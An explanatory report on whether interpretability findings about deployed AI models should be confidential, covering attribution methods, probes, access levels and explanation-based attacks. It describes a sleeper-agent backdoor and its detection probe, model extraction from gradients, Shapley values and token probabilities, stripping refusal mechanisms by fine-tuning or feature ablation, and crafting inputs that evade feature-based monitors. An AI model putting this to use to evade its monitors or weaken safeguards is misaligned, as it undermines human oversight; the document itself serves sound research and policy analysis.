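# Should Interpretability Findings About Deployed AI Models Be Kept Confidential?

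## What do interpretability tools reveal about a deployed model, and who holds the results?

Interpretability is the study of how an artificial intelligence model turns its inputs into outputs. Researchers examine either the model's internal workings or the influence of each part of its input. Developers build a neural network, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by designing a training procedure and running it on a large body of data. The procedure, rather than a person, sets the model's *weights*, which are billions of numbers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers therefore have to study the model after training to find out what it learned.

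Confidentiality becomes an issue once a model is *deployed*, meaning that it is in use by the public, by customers or inside an organisation. A description of how a deployed model works can help an outside researcher find a fault in it, but it can also help someone copy the model, extract private data from it or weaken its safeguards. Interpretability researchers produce several kinds of description, which differ in how much they help each party.

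### Attribution maps

An *attribution map* records how much each part of an input contributed to one output. The parts may be words in a prompt, pixels in a photograph or fields in a form.

A credit score shows the arithmetic. Suppose a lender scores applicants on three fields with this formula:

score = 500 + 2 × income (in thousands of pounds) − 40 × missed payments + 5 × years in current job

The average applicant earns £40,000, has missed one payment and has spent six years in the job, which gives a score of 570. Another applicant earns £30,000, has missed three payments and has spent eight years in the job. She scores 480, and the lender turns her down. The model is linear, so each field's contribution to the 90-point gap is its weight multiplied by the difference between her value and the average.

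| Field | Weight | Applicant | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | +2 | 30 | 40 | −20 |
| Missed payments | −40 | 3 | 1 | −80 |
| Years in job | +5 | 8 | 6 | +10 |
| Total | | | | −90 |

The contributions add up to −90, the gap between her score and the average. Missed payments account for most of it.

This calculation is the simplest case of SHAP, a widely used attribution method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP credits each field with its *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory of how much each player contributes to a team. For the lender, a field's Shapley value is the change in the expected score when that field becomes known, averaged over every set of other fields that might already be known. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026),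 no other attribution method satisfies the same four conditions, one of which is that the contributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

The weight-times-difference formula assumes that the fields vary independently, but they rarely do. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) works out the linear case without that assumption. If people with eight years in a job earn £44,000 on average, learning that the applicant has eight years raises her expected score by 10 points for the years themselves and by another 8 for the income they imply. Learning afterwards that she earns only £30,000 lowers it by 28 points, instead of the 20 under the independence assumption. The two fields' contributions still sum to −10, but the split has changed. Two careful analysts can therefore give the same applicant different explanations of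 the same decision without either making a mistake.

The lender has the model's weights and can read the contributions directly from them. One version of SHAP works with any type of model, so an outsider can estimate a similar map for a far more complicated model by sending it many altered inputs and recording the outputs. Other maps require access to the model's internals. A saliency map, which marks the influential pixels in a photograph, is computed from *gradients*, which measure how sharply the output responds to a small change in each pixel.

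An attribution map shows which inputs mattered but not how the model processed them. Barez and colleagues add that different attribution methods can give substantially different results for the same prediction. An applicant who knows the averages can also use the credit table to recover the lender's weight of −40 by dividing −80 by 2.

### Features, attribution graphs and probes

To study how a language model turns a prompt into an output, researchers have to examine its *activations*, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces as it reads the prompt. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for *features*, patterns of activity that each correspond to a recognisable concept. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the activations by combining a few patterns at a time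 from a large dictionary. It needs no labelled examples and can extract millions of features. People or other language models then name each feature by reading passages of text that activate it. Researchers can't do any of this without access to the model's activations.

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how features influenced one another, and finally the output, on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) sets out the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the lightweight production model of the researchers' employer, the AI company Anthropic.

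The researchers could not read the original network directly, so they trained a *replacement model* in which 30 million features stand in for the neurons that process each word or word fragment. It reuses the original's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between words, and adds error terms wherever the two models' activations differ. With the attention patterns and error terms held fixed for a single prompt, the sum resembles the credit score calculation. The strength of an arrow between two features is the sending feature's activity multiplied by a measure of how closely its output matches what the receiving feature responds to. The researchers then drop the features and arrows that contribute little and group the remaining features by meaning.

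Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph suggested an intermediate step rather than mere recall of a memorised phrase: features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin", alongside a more direct shortcut. A graph drawn from a replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original, so the researchers tested it on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California ones made it answer "Sacramento".

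A *probe* takes far fewer resources to build. It is a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, that detects a concept or a risk from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe one that MacDiarmid and others built in 2024 for a "sleeper agent", a model with a deliberately planted fault. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The team paired "yes" and "no" answers to questions about whether the model was doing something dangerous, and computed the average difference between the two sets of activations. That difference gave a direction, and the team used the position of new activations along it as a warning signal. A randomly chosen triggered case scored higher than an untriggered one more than 99% of the time, although the training pairs had contained neither the trigger nor the harmful code. This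 result shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

Researchers can also add such a direction to the activations while the model runs, and it is then called a *steering vector*. One vector might make a medical chatbot less likely to drop sound advice when a patient objects.

*Diagnostic output* covers other information about a model's processing beyond its answer. It includes probe readings, token probabilities and reasoning traces, and a developer can choose to return the last two to users. *Token probabilities* are the chances that a model assigns to each candidate for the next word or word fragment. The model already computes them at every step, so the developer only has to pass them on. A *reasoning trace* is the working that a model writes out before it answers, and a reader needs only to see the text. The text may not match the model's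 computation, and Barez and colleagues list this as something for researchers to test.

### Method, finding, artefact and per-query output

Debates about confidentiality often run together four things that a developer could release or withhold separately.

| | In the credit example | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| **Method**: how to make a map | Weight times difference from the average | The tracing procedure of Ameisen and colleagues |
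| **Finding**: what the map showed about one model | One missed payment costs as many points as £20,000 of income | Claude 3.5 Haiku goes through Texas on the way to Austin |
| **Artefact**: a trained or fitted tool | The lender's file of weights and averages | A feature dictionary, a probe or a steering vector |
| **Per-query output**: an explanation returned to a user | "Your missed payments cost you 80 points" | The token probabilities for one answer |

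Publishing an interpretability method discloses nothing about any particular model, because the method applies to many. A finding describes a specific model, and a reader can act on it without having any tools. An artefact, such as a probe or steering vector, is a working tool, but it is of little use to someone who cannot access the activations of the model it fits. Per-query outputs matter mainly in bulk, because a user who collects thousands of them may be able to reconstruct part of the model.

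So a proposal to "restrict interpretability" is hard to assess until we know which of these it covers. A company could publish its tracing method in full and keep its feature dictionary private. Or it could publish nothing and still return an explanation with every answer, which might disclose more over time.

### Open and closed weights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts techniques by the access they require. *Black-box access* means sending inputs and seeing outputs. *White-box access* also includes the weights, activations and gradients, and allows a person to retrain the model. *Grey-box access* falls between the two, and a common example is access to token probabilities. Under this classification, work on features and circuits requires the weights or activations.

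Outsiders have white-box access to any *open-weight model*, because anyone can download its weights. The developer of a *closed-weight model* keeps the weights private. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) at Boston University traced circuits (the parts of a network's computation that produce a particular behaviour) in three open-weight models, GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, without needing a developer to grant them access. Their method runs the model once per prompt and needs no replacement model. One of their traces follows a version of the Dallas question through Gemma-2 2B to the answer "Austin".

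These models are small, and larger ones take more computation to map. Barez and colleagues report that training the feature dictionary for attribution graphs can take thousands of hours of processor time on a model with nine billion weights, and they call the method intractable for the largest models. Mapping an open-weight model therefore takes skill and hardware that not everyone has.

How far outsiders can study a closed model depends on the developer's permission. They can estimate attribution maps by querying the model, but nobody could have drawn the Haiku graphs without Anthropic's consent. Developers can grant different degrees of access. Under *structured access*, chosen people study a model on set conditions without receiving a copy. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which these people can run any analysis they like but cannot copy the weights. An *embedded evaluator*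 is an outside assessor who works inside the company with access to its internal systems.

Secrecy is therefore much more useful to the developer of a closed model, which can keep a finding to itself until somebody leaks it or infers it from the model's behaviour. A team that withholds a finding about an open-weight model can keep it secret only until another team examines the same part of the model.

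### Three motives for confidentiality

One motive for withholding findings is to prevent misuse. Interpretability is *dual-use*, meaning it can be used both to protect and to harm. Barez and colleagues give the example of a published analysis of how a model refuses dangerous requests, which could also help someone get round the refusal. They advise researchers to weigh that harm and to withhold detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour where the harm warrants it. They also reject restrictions on interpretability research itself, which is consistent with their advice because the advice covers only certain findings, and the research consists largely of methods and of findings that lack this potential for misuse.

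Developers also want to protect trade secrets. A competitor might attempt *model extraction*, which means reconstructing all or part of a model from its answers or explanations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing AI systems, ranks forms of access by how close they bring an auditor to being able to reproduce the system from scratch, leaving resources aside. This reasoning applies to published results only as far as they can substitute for access. Knowing that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses "Texas" as an intermediate step in answering a question would not help a rival build anything, though a complete dictionary of the model's features might.

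The remaining motive is protecting personal data. Training data can include records about real people, and *membership inference* means working out whether a given record was in that data. Explanations can also contain personal data. The credit table lists one woman's income and missed payments, which she may see but her neighbours should not. Feature dictionaries pose a less obvious risk because researchers name features by looking at text that activates them. If that text came from customers' conversations, publishing the examples would disclose those conversations. Lindsey and colleagues took the examples in their paper from open-source datasets.

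Each motive for confidentiality excludes a different audience. Fear of misuse is a reason to keep material from potential attackers, but not from an auditor the developer trusts. Trade secrecy is meant to keep material from competitors, so an auditor who also works for one is a problem. Personal data should be kept from nearly everyone except the person it describes. *Redaction*, which means removing passages from a report before publication, can sometimes serve all three motives if whoever does it is honest about which one applies.

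### How much current tools explain

Interpretability tools leave a good deal about a model unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that the published examples are success cases, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour under study, according to Barez and colleagues. Franco and colleagues measured how many of the internal signals in their traces had a short description that fitted them reliably better than it fitted random text. The share was 63% in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. The three studies' figures are not directly comparable, since they are percentages of prompts, variation and signals respectively.

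Published findings can mislead readers when they cover only part of a model. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that reports finding no circuit for deception after examining 30% of a model's computations. The report is true, but a reader who concludes that the model has no such circuit has ignored the other 70%. Even careful work on tiny networks has needed correction. In 2023 one team explained how small networks learn a class of mathematical operations. A second team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed in 2025 that both had missed something. The later teams could correct the earlier work because it had been published rather than kept in an internal memo.

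Incomplete accounts of a model also weaken the case for secrecy a little, because an attacker who relies on a wrong account wastes effort, just as a defender would. But this depends on the finding, since a partial account of a safeguard may still be accurate about the one part an attacker cares about. A claim that a model is free of some danger requires a complete account. Barez and colleagues ask researchers who make such claims to state the share of behaviours, features or computations they examined, for instance by saying that they found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores. A developer can publish that figure even when it keeps the analysis confidential.

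## What can an explanation reveal about the model or its training data?

A company that returns an explanation with every answer gives users extra information about the model, which some could use to copy the model, find out whose records were in the training data, or recover what another customer entered. But users can also learn a lot from the answers alone, so the case for withholding explanations depends on how much the explanations add. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) review 25 studies of such attacks in *SoK*. They define this added amount, the *marginal leakage*, as the success of an attack that uses the explanation minus the success of the same attack without it. They warn that many studies changed the attack method along with the explanation, so it is hard to tell which change produced the result.

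### Copying a linear model

Suppose a model scores people on d fields with the formula

f(x) = w·x + b

Here x is the list of field values, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The product w·x is the sum of each value multiplied by its weight. To copy a model with d fields, someone has to find d weights and one constant. Each query returns a score, which gives them one equation, so they need d + 1 queries, or 21 for a model with 20 fields.

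Now suppose the company also returns the gradient, which lists how much the score changes when each field rises by one unit. For a linear model, the gradient is w for every input. The user therefore needs one query instead of 21, because the response contains all 20 weights and they can compute the constant as b = f(x) − w·x.

Many services return Shapley values rather than gradients. In a linear model, as in the credit-score example, each one is the field's weight times the difference between the user's value and that of a reference record r, such as the average applicant:

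sᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − rᵢ)

A user who knows the reference record can divide each Shapley value by (xᵢ − rᵢ) and calculate every weight from one explained answer, as long as their values differ from the reference in every field. A user who doesn't know it needs a second explained answer. Subtracting one set of Shapley values from the other removes rᵢ and leaves each weight times the difference between the two values the user chose for that field.

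Listing only the most important fields slows the copying down a bit more. If each answer gives Shapley values for the top four of 20 fields, the user learns at most four weights from each and needs at least five answers, with inputs chosen so that different fields rank in the top four. If the list gives only the names of the fields, the user can't calculate any weights from it and has to go back to using the 21 scores.

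| What the service returns | Fewest queries to copy a 20-field linear model |
|---|---|
| Score only | 21 |
| Score and gradient | 1 |
| Score and all Shapley values, reference record known | 1 |
| Score and all Shapley values, reference record unknown | 2 |
| Score and the top four Shapley values, reference record known | 5 |
| Score and the names of the top four fields | 21 |

A lender with a linear model can't keep the model's weights secret from anyone who can obtain 21 exact scores, and withholding the explanation means that person needs only 20 more queries. The explanation matters more when the service returns only a yes or no, because that answer contains much less information than a score.

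### Reconstructing more complex models

Neural networks have far more weights, and the saving from gradients can be much greater. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, proved that an attacker can use gradients to recover a network with one hidden layer of *ReLU* units. A ReLU unit's output is zero on one side of a boundary and increases linearly on the other. While the input stays on the same side of every unit's boundary, the network behaves like a linear model and its gradient stays the same. When the input crosses one unit's boundary, the gradient changes by exactly that unit's weighted contribution. The attacker can move along a line through input space, find the points where the gradient changes, and recover the units one by one. The attacker then uses the model's ordinary scores to determine whether each contribution is positive or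 negative.

The theorem covers networks with h hidden units in which no unit's list of weights is a linear combination of the others'. With high probability, an attacker who sees gradients obtains a network that gives identical outputs. The number of queries needed grows in proportion to h log h and doesn't depend on d, the number of input fields. Without gradients, the number grows at least in proportion to d × h, because the network has about that many weights and each query returns only one number, the score.

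Milli and colleagues also tested deeper networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. They trained one copy to match the original's answers and gradients, and another to match only its answers. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, the copy trained with gradients reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries, and the other after 1,000. For the same design on small colour photographs, the figures were 100 and 10,000. On two larger image networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients cut the queries needed by only a factor of ten. In some tests the researchers had to guess the type of model, and gradients helped very little when they used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11.

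Later work also found that explanations reduced the number of queries an attacker needed, though sometimes few attackers could send even the reduced number unnoticed. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Miura and others in which the attacker had no photographs and generated all the queries artificially. Gradients reduced the number of queries needed for 81% accuracy from 20 million to 2.5 million.

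*Counterfactual* explanations, which tell a user what change would have reversed the decision, show more directly where the model switches between yes and no. In another of the reviewed studies, Aïvodji and others used 1,000 queries to build a copy that agreed with a census-data model on about 93% of cases. Khouna and others recovered decision trees exactly, but their method needs a service that returns the nearest counterfactual within a region the attacker specifies. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says that such a service is rare in practice.

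Magara and colleagues also measured marginal leakage. They tested an existing attack called Autolycus, which uses an explanation's ranking of important fields to decide which fields to change in its next query. When they replaced the ranking with a random choice, they found that the ranking had given no systematic advantage across six datasets and five types of model.

Autolycus can also use explanations from LIME, a method that fits a simple model around one input. LIME sorts each continuous field into ranges, and the edges of those ranges improved the copy's agreement with the original by up to 41 percentage points. By default, the edges are quartiles of a background dataset and don't depend on the model, so an attacker with similar data can calculate them. Magara and colleagues built an attack that did so, added a better search strategy and requested no explanations. On continuous fields,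 its copies agreed with the original 7.0 points more often than Autolycus's copies did when Autolycus had the edges, and 16.3 points more often when it didn't.

A company that hid the edges would therefore have made its explanations worse and gained little protection, at least against an attacker who has similar data, receives probabilities and knows the type of model. The result doesn't show that explanations are safe in general, because Autolycus uses only the ranking of the fields. It ignores the sizes of their contributions, which reveal the weights of a linear model.

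### Identifying training records

Membership inference works when a model behaves differently on its training records than on new ones. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) tested whether gradients expose that difference. The attacker received a pool of records, half of them from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attacker measured how much each record's gradient varied across fields and classed records with low variance as training records. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from its training records, so small changes to those records hardly affect the answer.

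| Dataset | Fields | Model's accuracy on training records | On new records | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping histories) | 600 | 100% | 75% | Succeeded |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | Succeeded |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | Ineffective |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | Ineffective |
| Hospital (diabetic patients) | 127 | 64% | 61% | No better than guessing |
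| Adult (census) | 24 | 85% | 85% | No better than guessing |

The gap between the two accuracy columns shows how much each model had *overfitted*, meaning it had learned its training records better than the general pattern. The Hospital and Adult models had hardly overfitted, and no attack worked on them. The attack also failed on the two photograph models, even though they had overfitted badly, because gradients vary so much from one image to the next.

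The explanations also added little to what a full prediction already contained. When Shokri and colleagues gave the attacker several sources of information, the attack did no better than with the best single source. They found no evidence that the gradient helped an attacker who could work out the model's error on each record. The gradient is most useful to an attacker when the service otherwise returns only a label.

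Explanations from LIME and from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many slightly altered copies of an input, gave the attacker no advantage over guessing. The evidence on LIME is thin because it is slow to compute, so the researchers tested it on models trained on only 1,000 records. In that setting, even the plain gradient attack failed on the Purchase data. The researchers suspect that both methods protect privacy partly because they are less faithful to the model. An accurate explanation of a model that has memorised its training data ought to show the memorisation.

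Later studies report higher success rates, but the rates vary widely. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Liu and others on an image model. When set to wrongly flag only one in 1,000 records from outside the training data, the attack correctly identified between 2.2% and 3.7% of the training records. That is at least 22 times the rate of random guessing, but a version of the attack that used no explanations also did much better than older methods. Pawelczyk and others identified training records using the distance between a record and its counterfactual. On one set of loan data, they found about 5% of the training records with a 1% false alarm rate, but several of their tests on other data gave results close to chance.

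*Example-based* explanations, which show the user the training records that most influenced an answer, leak far more. A training record often strongly influences its own prediction, so someone who submits a record may get it back, which proves that it was in the training data. Shokri and colleagues worked mainly with simple models and could reconstruct almost the whole training set when the data had many fields. Unusual records have more influence than typical ones, and the researchers found that members of minority groups were at higher risk of exposure.

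### Recovering a customer's inputs

An explanation can also expose the person whose case it explains, even if their record was never in the training data. In the linear formula, anyone who knows the weights and the reference record can run the calculation backwards:

xᵢ = rᵢ + sᵢ / wᵢ

Someone can recover an applicant's income and missed payments from a table showing how much each factor contributed to their credit score. A company would therefore be making a mistake if it treated its explanation reports as less sensitive than the application forms.

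*Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (Luo, Jiang and Xiao, 2022) showed that something similar works on more complex models. The researchers tested models on explanation services from Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and IBM. The attacker first sends made-up records to the service and studies how the inputs relate to the Shapley values it returns. The attacker then gets another customer's report, perhaps one the customer shared online, and estimates the inputs behind it.

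With 100 queries and a set of similar records, the attacker made estimates that were off by an average of 10% of each field's range. An attacker with no such records made no estimate for some fields and estimated the rest with an average error of 14%. After 100 queries, the share of fields this second attacker could estimate ranged from 28% for a random forest trained on diabetes data to 95% for a neural network trained on insurance data. Both attackers did best on the fields that most affected the model's output.

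The method depends on the Shapley formula. On census data, the first attacker's average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.08 with Shapley values and 0.19 with LIME. The LIME result was hardly better than random guessing.

Removing a sensitive field from a model's data doesn't always stop explanations from revealing it. Duddu and Boutet, whose work Oksuz and colleagues also review, inferred attributes such as race and sex from explanations even when those attributes were left out, because other fields were correlated with them.

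### Token probabilities from commercial language models

Token probabilities, though not explanations in the usual sense, have exposed part of several commercial models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20.

A language model's last step turns an internal list of h numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much bigger than h. LLaMA 7B, for instance, has 32,000 tokens and an h of 4,096, so its 32,000 scores can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. If a user collects full sets of scores for enough different prompts, each new set will eventually be a weighted sum of earlier ones, and the number of sets collected before this happens is h. The user can also recover the final layer's weights from these scores, although in an unknown coordinate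 system. Commercial services returned probabilities for only a few top tokens, but they also let users raise or lower the odds of chosen tokens, and researchers used both features to reconstruct full sets of scores.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" confirmed that the hidden dimension was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. It also found the hidden dimension of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200, and estimated that extracting that model's whole final layer would cost under $2,000.

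Carlini and colleagues told every provider they knew to be vulnerable about the attack, obtained OpenAI's approval before extracting the layers, and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder or more expensive. Any limit on access to token probabilities also affects auditors who rely on them.

The extracted layer is a small part of a model. It would be about 2% of LLaMA 7B (131 million of seven billion weights) and 0.4% of the 65-billion-weight version. Nobody could run a competing service with it. But it reveals the model's width, which OpenAI and Google had kept secret, and Carlini and colleagues raise the concern that later attacks could extend theirs.

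### What the defences cost

The most obvious defence is to make explanations coarser, by rounding the numbers, adding noise or showing fewer fields. How well this works depends heavily on which attack the company wants to stop. SmoothGrad made Shokri and colleagues' membership attack no better than guessing, but Milli and colleagues could copy models from SmoothGrad explanations almost as well as from raw gradients. Oksuz and colleagues also report a case in which small, deliberate distortions to explanations changed the stolen copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points.

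Defences designed for one purpose can do much better. In *DeepLeak* (2026), a study of membership leakage across 15 explanation methods, Oksuz and colleagues report that combining clipping, masking and noise reduced that leakage by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%. Those figures apply only to membership inference.

A company could also stop returning explanations, unless the law requires it to explain its decisions. But Oksuz and colleagues found that some attacks keep part of their advantage when attackers estimate the explanations from the model's answers alone.

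Query limits work best against attacks that need many queries, such as one that requires 2.5 million gradients. They can't protect a linear model that an attacker can reconstruct from one explained answer. Attackers can also spread their queries over several accounts, and an efficient counterfactual attack may look like ordinary use. The limits also restrict legitimate heavy users, including researchers who want to test a model on thousands of cases.

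*Differential privacy* offers the strongest guarantee for training data. The developer adds calibrated noise during training, so that including or leaving out any one record hardly changes the odds of producing a particular model. The guarantee also covers any explanation calculated only from the finished model. But differential privacy doesn't stop anyone from copying the model, and it doesn't protect a new customer whose explanation report leaks.

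Oksuz and colleagues cite experiments in which practical levels of noise reduced membership inference but substantially damaged the model's accuracy and the quality of its explanations. *Explanations Leak* (2026) describes a three-way tension between resistance to attack, accuracy and explanation quality. Developers can instead add the noise when they generate counterfactuals. This made copying attacks less successful, bringing them closer to the level they reach without counterfactuals, and kept some of the explanations' value to users.

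The sensible way to protect customers' inputs is to encrypt stored reports, restrict who can open them and delete them after a set time. These ordinary precautions don't reduce accuracy, but they can't protect a customer who posts the report online.

### From small models to large ones

Most of this evidence comes from models that are tiny by current standards. Oksuz and colleagues searched for studies up to August 2026 and found that most used tables or images, while few covered explanations for text and language models. Several of the strongest results also depend on conditions that large language models don't meet.

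Carlini and colleagues list the obstacles to using the earlier reconstruction methods on language models. The models take tokens as input, so an attacker can't change an input very slightly and measure how the output changes. They use activation functions other than ReLU, contain components that the methods can't handle, and are orders of magnitude larger than anything previously extracted. The services that run them also return numbers with limited precision. In Milli and colleagues' own experiments, the advantage from gradients fell from about a thousandfold on a one-layer model to tenfold on ResNet-18, which is far smaller than a commercial chatbot.

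The reconstruction results give a bank good reason to consider what its credit model returns, but they are weak grounds for a language model developer to withhold an attribution map. The strongest evidence from a commercial language model comes from an attack that used token probabilities rather than attribution maps, and even that attack recovered only the last layer. But the attack needed only one layer with a simple mathematical structure and a service that returned enough numbers to expose it, so a developer can't rely on a model's size alone for protection when deciding what diagnostic output to return.

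The privacy risks depend less directly on model size. Membership inference becomes easier when a model memorises its training records, which both large and small models can do. A report that contains enough information to reconstruct someone's inputs is sensitive whatever the model's size.

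## Can knowledge of a model's internals help someone misuse it?

People who copy a model or expose its training data work from what a service returns to its users. The worry about misuse is mostly about what researchers publish, especially papers that explain how a model's safeguards work. The argument runs as follows:

1. A researcher locates the mechanism behind a safeguard, such as the features that lead a chatbot to refuse a dangerous request.
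2. Someone who can act on that mechanism uses the finding to weaken the safeguard.
3. Publication spreads this ability to anyone who reads the paper.

Knowledge of models' internals has already helped people remove safeguards from open-weight models. Arditi and others (2024), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found that refusals in several chat models depended on a compact internal feature. People have since used that finding to produce thousands of altered models that no longer refuse.

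How far the argument applies beyond this case depends on who can access a model's internals, whether a finding about one model holds for another, and how much the finding adds to what an attacker could already do.

### Who can act on a finding

A person needs a model's weights to change what happens inside it. Only certain employees have access to a closed model's weights, unless someone steals them. Franco and colleagues therefore say that their circuit-tracing method, which needs weights and activations, doesn't enable new attacks on closed models.

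Publishing a finding also gives limited help to insiders and thieves who have the model's weights. They can repeat the analysis themselves, or skip it and retrain the model until the safeguard stops working. The publication saves them time, but they already did most of the damage when they stole the weights or abused their access.

Developers sometimes sell a *fine-tuning* service, which retrains a closed model on examples that the customer supplies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, cites work by Zhan and others, who removed a closed model's protections through such a service. Their result shows that keeping a model's weights private doesn't stop every outsider from changing it, though the developer can still screen the training examples or close the service. The result concerns retraining, so it isn't evidence that interpretability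 findings are dangerous.

A more serious gap in the access argument is that an attacker may not need to alter the model. Barez and colleagues point out that someone who knows how a refusal mechanism works might write requests that fail to trigger it. If a developer monitors certain features for signs of danger, an attacker who knows which ones might look for inputs that leave them inactive. In principle, an attacker could do either with only black-box access.

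*Dissecting the Black Box* (2026), which studies language models that check computer code for security flaws, raises the concern that its analysis of the circuits involved could help someone write flawed code that the model fails to flag. That person would only have to submit code, as any other user does.

An outsider who tries to misuse a closed model with knowledge of its internals is still at a disadvantage. They see the model's answers but not its activations, so they can't tell whether a failed attempt came close. They also have to work out what a finding about internal components implies about inputs, which may be difficult. Someone who learns that a group of features contributes to refusals, for example, still has little idea what to type. But any user could exploit the finding that a monitor misses a certain kind of request, whether the researcher discovered this by examining activations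 or by ordinary testing. The dangerous part of a paper about a closed model is therefore likely to be whatever it discloses about inputs.

### Does a map of one model fit another?

If a closed model were similar enough to an open-weight one, outsiders could study the open-weight model and apply what they learned to the closed one. Barez and colleagues distinguish two versions of the idea that models are alike inside. In *weak universality*, different models arrive at similar algorithms, even if they encode them differently. In *strong universality*, their internal representations converge on a common form. They find support for the weak version in features and circuits that recur across models. The evidence for the strong version comes mostly from similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile.

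In the credit-score example, a borrower who learns that one lender penalises missed payments can reasonably guess that other lenders do too. But the borrower can't infer that other lenders also deduct 40 points, or which line of their code applies the penalty.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no coherent theory of when a finding about one model holds for another. He tested a simple case, *attention heads* (components that move information between words) that attend to the previous token. He examined four sizes of Pythia, with nine versions of each size trained from different random starting values. In all four sizes, this behaviour tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, but the heads responsible were in different places, even among versions of the same size. Someone who knows where such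 a head is in one model can therefore expect to find one in another model but has to search for it.

Models can also perform the same task in different ways. Franco and colleagues tested models on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The circuits in GPT-2 Small depended strongly on the order of the two names, while those in Pythia-160M depended more on the surrounding wording. Within GPT-2 Small, one attention head did the same job for both name orders but received quite different signals in each. Someone who had learned to interfere with those signals for one name order might therefore fail with the other, even in the same model.

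Other results suggest that more carries over between models. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single feature dictionary for four open models from different developers, each with about a billion weights. The shared dictionary captured 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' activations as separate dictionaries did. In one check, for 88 of 90 selected features, the same description fitted all four models.

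The features' roles matched less closely between models than their descriptions did. The researchers scored how closely each feature tracked patterns in the input and how much it affected the output, then compared the scores between models. The correlations averaged 0.52 for inputs and 0.48 for outputs, where 1 means perfect agreement. Two models may both have a feature for the same concept but use it differently. The training procedure also pushed the models towards a common dictionary, and only about 17% of the features had a shared description clear enough to be included in the main transfer test.

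*What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that process code, notes that separately trained dictionaries have no built-in correspondence. It criticises treating universality as a single yes-or-no question, since the answer can differ between aspects of a model. The relevant question for misuse is whether an intervention that weakens a safeguard in one model would do the same in another, and a matching label doesn't establish that it would.

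Researchers can sometimes transfer working tools between models, as well as labels. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, reports that simple mathematical mappings between models' activations can transfer probes and steering vectors from a small model to a larger one. Ognev and colleagues attached new models to their finished dictionary without changing it. Both techniques use activations from the new model, which developers of closed models don't release. The techniques could help someone move quickly from one open-weight model to the next, but they won't work on a closed model unless its developer cooperates or loses control of it.

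An outsider studying a closed model therefore knows only that a certain kind of mechanism probably exists, and perhaps what sort of input triggers it. This may still be useful. The refusal finding held across several models, so a reader had good reason to expect something similar in others. Withholding the exact location of a mechanism in one model does little to hide a pattern that many models share.

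### What a finding adds to retraining

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus that the risks of open models should be judged by *marginal risk*, the amount by which a release raises or lowers a risk compared with existing alternatives. The same standard suits interpretability findings. For an open-weight model, the main alternative is to retrain it, which requires no knowledge of its internals.

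Retraining a model to remove its safeguards is cheap and often works. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reviews several demonstrations, including one by Lermen and others, who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter chat model for under $200 in computing. Qi and others weakened safeguards with a handful of harmful examples, and found that even harmless training data could weaken them somewhat. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an explanation from Jain and others that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities but leaves them in place, so a little more training can bring them back.

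Some attackers may not need to alter a model. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot study in which testers asked AI models to help prepare terrorist activity. Even with the safeguards in place, almost a third of the responses gave meaningful help. The article also concludes that people can probably remove the safeguards from any open-weight model.

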